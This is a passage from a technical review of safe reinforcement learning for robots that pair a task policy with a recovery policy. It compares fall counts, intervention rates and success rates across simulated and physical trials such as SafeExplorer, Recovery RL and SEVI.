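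CPO's reward of 1,153 on Ant is only slightly more than the robot could earn by standing still, because it gets 1 point per step for staying upright, or about 1,000 over a full attempt. The two-policy method can also make the robot this cautious. When the researchers restricted the task policy to a very small region throughout training, Ant fell only four times but earned just 990.

### Falls before the task begins

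The recovery policy also had to learn, and its training caused many falls. Let F be the number of falls while the robot learns its task, P the number while the recovery policy learns, and n the number of later training runs that use the same recovery policy. Each run's share of the total is

F + P/n.

For one Ant run, F is 866 and P is 17,723, for a total of 18,589 falls. PPO had 37,600, so this is a reduction by a factor of only 2.0. The next table shows how the advantage over PPO depends on reuse.

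| Robot | Falls while recovery learned | Reduction without these falls | Reduction, one run | Reduction, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 168 | 255× | 21.3× | 200× |
| Ant | 17,723 | 43× | 2.0× | 29× |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 21× | 2.8× | 18× |

The researchers give that figure because they used each recovery policy in about 40 of their own runs. The column for one run would better fit a company that trains a robot for a single task.

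Counting these falls also changes the comparison with single-policy methods. For a single run on Ant, the two-policy method has 18,589 falls, about 22 times CPO's 838, although it earns more than twice as much reward. It would have to reuse the recovery policy in at least seven runs to have fewer falls per run than PPO-Lagrangian. On Go1, it has fewer falls than PPO-Lagrangian even for a single run, with 6,299 against 12,859.

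Falls during recovery training may do less damage because they can happen in a simulator or in a rig that catches the robot, before it works near people or furniture. Still, the comparison gives the split an advantage, because its recovery policies trained beforehand for between 3 million and 10 million steps, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian received no equivalent training.

### What the "Recovery RL" row tests

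The version of Recovery RL in this comparison keeps action relabelling but has no learned safety critic. It switches policies based on the robot's posture instead of the proposed action, and its task policy learns with PPO instead of soft actor-critic. *SafeExplorer* made these changes so that the methods with recovery would differ only in how they learn from the recovery policy's steps. The row therefore tests relabelling in an on-policy algorithm and gives little evidence of how the original Recovery RL would have done on these robots.

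A separate set of runs tested the adapted Recovery RL with three sizes of the region in which the task policy acts. With the best setting for Ant, it still fell 15,628 times and earned a reward of only 103. On Go1, it averaged between 1,566 and 2,963 falls, depending on the size. For the two smaller sizes, the difference from the new method's 830 falls could be due to chance. The new method's reward was clearly higher, at 5,509 against 3,808 for the best of the three sizes.

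The results on Ant also depended heavily on how the task policy learned. All the methods with recovery in the first table used the same recovery policy and the same kind of switch, yet their falls ranged from 866 to 55,202. The largest improvement came from imitating successful rescues. When the new method ran without this imitation, Ant fell 35,481 times and earned 174.

Leaving recovery steps out of the policy gradient did not help on its own. On Ant, a variant that left them in had 4,505 falls and a return of 1,364, far better than the variants that left them out but did not imitate rescues. It also had a higher return than the full method on HalfCheetah and Go1, but with 11 times as many falls on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as many on Go1. We therefore cannot tell from one two-policy method whether two policies are better than one.

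Goodall and Belardinelli tested their own version of the design on tabular tasks and the submarine game Seaquest. The tabular results agreed with their theory, and comparable methods could not reliably satisfy the safety constraint while maximising reward. On Seaquest, their neural version reduced violations and achieved good returns compared with similar methods. All of these methods used DreamerV3 to learn the game, so a better learning algorithm cannot explain the advantage.

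### When recovery is worse than none

On Ant, the adapted Recovery RL fell 38% more often than PPO with no recovery policy. During training with *SafeExplorer*'s method, 8.7% of the recovery policy's rescue attempts on Ant ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and at most 3% on Go1. The researchers attribute Ant's higher rate to the recovery policy's training reward, which penalised strong movements even though a four-legged robot may need them to regain its balance.

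An unreliable recovery policy can trap the robot in a cycle. The task policy leaves the safe region, the rescue fails, and the attempt ends. Unless the task policy learns to avoid that state or recover from it, the next attempt fails the same way. If the task policy is also trained to imitate successful rescues, it gradually learns to steady the robot, which breaks the cycle. With imitation added, all ten Ant runs passed a reward of 2,250, typically after 24 falls, while no run of any other method in the table reached it. The researchers chose this target, but the gap in final rewards is so large that a somewhat different target would give the same result.

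On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, bad recovery policies did even more harm. With them, the robot fell about three times as often as with PPO alone and failed to learn the task. A recovery policy's reward during its own training did not predict how well it worked alongside a task policy.

A better test was to start the recovery policy in states from which the robot would otherwise fall, and count how often it prevented the fall. *SafeExplorer* recommends doing this before training the task policy, using states close to those where control will switch to the recovery policy. The test takes little effort and may prevent thousands of falls in a training run that was unlikely to work.

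Random disturbances can also make rescues harder. Adding a low level of noise to every action on HalfCheetah made little difference. Doubling the noise raised the average number of falls from 182 to 388, and doubling it again raised the average to 1,659. The noise affected both policies, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from failed rescues.

### Measures that reveal problems

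The *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which the recovery policy acts. Averaged over training, it was 7.8% on HalfCheetah, 27.6% on Ant and 12.9% on Go1. By the end of training, it had dropped to almost zero on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Go1. A rate that stays high suggests that the task policy has not learned to avoid unsafe states. In one unsuccessful variant on Ant, the recovery policy acted on nearly every step throughout training, so the robot balanced briefly but never learned to walk.

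It is a good sign that the recovery policy rarely acts only if accidents are also rare. When the researchers fixed HalfCheetah's safe region at its largest size, the recovery policy did not act in any of the ten runs, and the robot fell 3,746 times on average. The switch was so permissive that the method became ordinary PPO. On Go1, a similarly wide region reduced falls by a factor of only 1.6 compared with PPO.

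The *recovery success rate* is the share of rescues that return the robot to safety without a violation. It should be measured from states that the task policy reaches, because the same recovery policy can do well with one task policy and badly with another. *SafeExplorer* measured it by replaying the recovery policy from every state in which it had taken over during one training run. On Ant, the recovery policy succeeded in 91% of 16,366 cases with the full method (about 1,400 failures), but in only 70% of 35,150 cases without imitation of successful rescues (about 10,400 failures). With the full method, the recovery policy took over less often and in states where it was more likely to succeed.

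Switching off the recovery policy shows how much the task policy depends on it. On Ant, the new method's task policy alone earned a reward of 3,124. The adapted Recovery RL's task policy earned 83 and fell 972 times, slightly more often than PPO. On Go1, the new method's task policy alone earned more reward than PPO, but it fell 912 times, only 18% less than PPO's 1,113. Most of its safety during training had therefore come from the recovery policy.

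This test should count accidents as well as reward. Near the end of another set of Ant runs, the average reward was almost the same with recovery (2,906) as without it (2,912), and the intervention rate rounded to zero. Yet with recovery off, the robot still fell about once in every eight attempts.

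## Has the design worked on physical robots?

The robots in *SafeExplorer* fell thousands of times, but they were simulated, and that many falls would rarely be acceptable on a physical robot. Some researchers have let the task policy learn on a physical robot, so the recovery policy had to prevent accidents while the task policy was still poor. Others trained both policies in simulation and used the robot only to test the finished policies. In both kinds of trial, robots with separate task and recovery policies did better than with most alternatives, but only a few trials ended without an accident.

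### Early trials of learning on the robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. An arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only a 48-by-64-pixel colour image from above. The researchers collected 6,000 offline transitions, 649 of which included a violation, by steering the tip into obstacles, as in the navigation tasks. The critic and a model-free recovery policy trained on these data and then kept learning on the robot. The recovery policy took over whenever the critic's value for a proposed movement exceeded 0.05.

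The researchers ran Recovery RL, an unconstrained agent and Lagrangian relaxation three times each. They report that Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next-best method. They counted both by attempt, so the result does not show how many collisions occurred per hour. They did not include SQRL, which filters risky actions without a second policy, in this trial. The advantage over Lagrangian relaxation may therefore come from checking each action before the arm moves rather than from the recovery policy. In another task, the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of its workspace, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the other two methods.

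In the obstacle task, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, whereas in the simulated Object Extraction task it was in control during nearly all of them. The critic had therefore rated the arm's movement as acceptable just before each collision, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the weak part. Even with an accurate critic, these settings would allow up to a 9% chance of a collision on the next step, so some collisions may have resulted from risks that the threshold permitted. A better recovery policy could have done little to prevent the collisions, because the switch did not activate it in time. Recovery was probably also easier here than in Object Extraction, since an arm that moves in small steps can stop or back away, while a toppling block keeps falling.

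A walking robot cannot always avoid an accident by stopping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a 12.7 kg robot dog, the Unitree A1, without a learned critic. The recovery policy took over if the robot's body was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. In the full method, the task policy regained control only if a simplified model of the robot's dynamics predicted that the robot would stay out of these dangerous states under that policy for a set number of steps.

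On the real robot, this prediction needed too much computation, so the researchers turned it off and let each rescue last one second. The hardware experiments therefore tested the posture-based trigger but not the model. Turning off the prediction may have made the robot less safe. In a simulated version of one task, the robot fell 551 times without the prediction and 204 times with a 20-step prediction. The researchers also replaced their learned recovery policy with a conventional controller they had tuned in simulation, because it worked better on the robot. They suggest that the controller transferred better because it had fewer adjustable parameters.

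The robot learned three skills. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the exact number of falls for the hardest, balancing on two legs.

| Skill | Training time on the robot | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to almost 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk, with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at the start | Feet 41% closer together than normal |
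| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | 4 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps, compared with one or two before |

The times add up to 102 minutes, while the paper's abstract gives 115. The 45 minutes exclude automatic repositioning and battery changes, which may explain the difference. The task policy learned the first two skills from scratch on the robot, but it had already trained on two-leg balance in simulation. In that task, the recovery controller still acted on two thirds of the steps at the end, so the low number of falls is weak evidence of how well the task policy could balance alone.

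Yang and colleagues also tried their own version of Recovery RL on the catwalk task. The robot did not fall with either method during the 4,000 steps before the first policy update, but the recovery policy acted on 75.6% of steps with Recovery RL and 6.8% with the posture-based trigger. The researchers had trained the Recovery RL critic in simulation on a policy designed to cause falls, and on the real robot it rated far too many actions as dangerous. Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained their critic on deliberate violations, but recorded them on the same robot that later practised the task. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that a critic trained in simulation may transfer badly, and it covers only the start of training.

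### Nine hours of training per method

*SEVI*, from 2026, reports a longer trial. A Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. Pressing too hard or entering certain regions around the slot counted as unsafe. The policies received images from two cameras and 19 measurements of the arm's position, velocity, force and torque. They chose ten actions per second, and each attempt could last up to 12 seconds.

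The recovery policy took over when the critic's risk estimate reached 0.65 or its uncertainty reached 0.45. Before the trial, the recovery policy trained on recordings of a person guiding the arm through 200 recoveries from states close to failure. The task policy started with 50 successful demonstrations and continued learning on the robot. The researchers trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy on 50 attempts.

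The table compares *SEVI*'s method with five alternatives. *SEVI* adds its critic and recovery policy to SERL, a software package for training robots directly on hardware. SAC stands for soft actor-critic, and its penalised version is a single-policy method.

| Method | What triggers recovery | Unsafe events per session | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | No recovery policy | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
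| SAC | No recovery policy | 49 ± 4 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | No recovery policy | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| Conventional critic with recovery | Risk | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| *SEVI* without uncertainty | Risk | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| *SEVI* | Risk or uncertainty | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

The conventional critic with recovery, the closest of these methods to Recovery RL, did about as well as the single policy with a penalty, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. This trial gives no clear evidence that two policies are better than one if the switch between them relies on risk alone. The advantage appeared only when the researchers added the uncertainty threshold, which cut unsafe events by about half and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points.

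The critics' detection rates may explain this result. In familiar conditions, the critic in *SEVI* detected 82% of unsafe attempts when it used both risk and uncertainty, but only 52% when it used risk alone. A good recovery policy cannot help much if the critic misses about half of the unsafe attempts, because the robot does not switch to it in those cases. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, detection with both measures fell to 57%, so the improvement may be smaller in an unfamiliar workspace.

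The researchers also repeated the trial with two recovery behaviours, "Hit-and-Recover" and "Stuck-and-Recover". The uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 with one behaviour and from 33 to 15 with the other, so the benefit did not depend on a particular recovery behaviour. Compared with the conventional critic, *SEVI* had 57% fewer unsafe events on the robot, a larger reduction than in either simulated task.

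*SEVI* reports how frequently the recovery policy intervened for only one session per method. In that session, interventions became less frequent as the task policy improved. After 175 minutes, the arm succeeded in 84% of attempts and took 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds with the conventional critic. Early in training, control sometimes switched repeatedly between the two policies because the task policy kept proposing actions that the switch rejected.

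The task policy in *SEVI* learned well without action relabelling, even though it trained on the actions that the arm executed, including those of the recovery policy. Recovery RL rarely completed Object Extraction without relabelling. The results differ possibly because the task policy in *SEVI* keeps training on its successful demonstrations, so it always has examples of how to do the task.

Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. If a person has to check the connector or reset the arm after each event, the robot can't practise unattended.

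### Policies trained only in simulation

Researchers can also finish training the policies before putting them on a robot. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a Unitree Go1 robot dog that runs at up to 3.1 m/s. Earlier robots of this kind usually stayed below 1 m/s when they had to avoid obstacles. An agile task policy makes the robot run towards a goal and tries to avoid obstacles. A learned *reach-avoid value* estimates whether the robot would reach the goal without a collision if this policy stayed in control.

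In its basic form, before the researchers add a discount for training, the value satisfies

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}},

where s′ is the next state under the agile policy. The function ζ is positive if the robot is in a collision, and l is zero or negative if it has reached the goal. Suppose the robot is on open ground, with ζ = −1 and l = 2. If the path ahead leads to a collision and V(s′) is 0.3, V(s) is also 0.3. If the path leads safely to the goal and V(s′) is −0.4, V(s) is −0.4. A positive value thus warns of a collision before it happens, or of a failure to reach the goal.

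The recovery policy takes over when the value reaches a threshold slightly below zero. The robot then searches for a speed, direction and turning rate that would bring the value back below the threshold while still moving the robot towards the goal. The recovery policy moves the legs to match them.

This value measures the risk of the agile policy alone, whereas Recovery RL's critic measures the risk of the composite policy. A state therefore does not receive a safe value just because the recovery policy could rescue the robot from it. He and colleagues also train the value after they finish training the agile policy, so the policy does not change while the value is being learned.

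He and colleagues report that their robot averaged 1.5 m/s and peaked at 2.5 m/s in a dim corridor with obstacles and moving people. Outdoors, it averaged 2.3 m/s and reached 3.0 m/s. It dodged a stroller, a swinging leg and a person walking in snow, and they describe its movement as collision-free. But all the learning took place in simulation, so the recovery policy on the real robot only had to protect a task policy that was already competent.

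In 2026, Cinun and Hu tested their filter on another robot dog, the Unitree Go2. The filter corrects unsafe commands instead of switching to a recovery policy. The task policy learned only in simulation. The robot tried to reach its goal 30 times in each of two obstacle layouts.

The method succeeded 22 times in one layout and 23 times in the other. The best competitor succeeded 19 times in the first layout, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 5 times in the second, where the method's advantage is clear. Cinun and Hu give only success rates for the real robot, so the number of safety violations is unknown. The method's 15 failures could include collisions, falls and timeouts.

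In their simulations, the task policy could gain a lot by learning from the filter's corrections. During training, the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed command would affect the corrected one, and updates the task policy accordingly. When the researchers left the correction out of this calculation, success in the hardest unfamiliar layout fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Removing a small penalty for corrections raised success in that layout from 61.4% to 76.2%, but lowered it from 98.8% to 95.6% in the easiest unfamiliar one. In the layouts it had trained on, the task policy succeeded in 99.7% of attempts with the filter on and 95.1% with it off.

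### Late measurements and imprecise movements

In a simulator, the switch can use the exact current state. On a robot, cameras and other sensors take time to produce a measurement, and the robot keeps moving while they do. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving toward an obstacle at 3.1 m/s is 31 cm closer to it than the sensors measured.

Cinun and Hu's filter updates ten times per second. At the filter's speed limit of 2 m/s, the robot travels 20 cm between updates, while the safety margin around its body is only 24 cm. Their continuous-time guarantee does not cover what happens between updates, hidden or moving obstacles, arbitrary errors in the laser measurements, or a robot that follows its commands inaccurately.

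Computation adds to the delay, but how much depends on the method. The critic in *SEVI* takes 2.6 milliseconds for the USB task, a small part of the 100 milliseconds between actions. Checking each of Cinun and Hu's safety conditions separately takes about 31 milliseconds, and their combined check takes 2.5 milliseconds. They measured both times on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a robot's own computer could be slower. On Yang and colleagues' robot, the prediction took too much computation to be used.

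Robots also do not always move exactly as commanded. Cables move the da Vinci robot's arms, and the same command can leave the tip in slightly different places depending on how the cables moved before. Thananjeyan and colleagues ignored this effect, although the task required a precision of 2 mm and the arm's own position readings determined whether it had succeeded. They also trained a neural network to detect collisions from the robot's readings. If that network misses a collision, the safety critic learns that the movement was safe. This problem does not arise in simulation, because the simulator computes when two objects touch.

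### Resets and deliberate accidents

Preventing accidents also reduces how often someone has to reset the robot by hand. Yang and colleagues' robot walked back to its starting position after each attempt and needed no manual resets while it learned the efficient gait or the catwalk. *SEVI* describes continuous supervision and resets as an obstacle to training robots on complex tasks. Its recovery policy reduces the number of accidents that need attention, but a person first had to guide the arm through the 200 recoveries.

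As in the simulated trials, preparing a method can cause more accidents than training with it. *SEVI* used 50 failed attempts to set the two thresholds, while its three training sessions had about 45 unsafe events in total. It avoided about 41 unsafe events per session compared with SERL, so two sessions would offset those 50 failures. Any failures used to train the critic would add to the 50. Yang and colleagues adjusted their trigger on the real robot under a random policy, and their count of falls covers only the training that followed.
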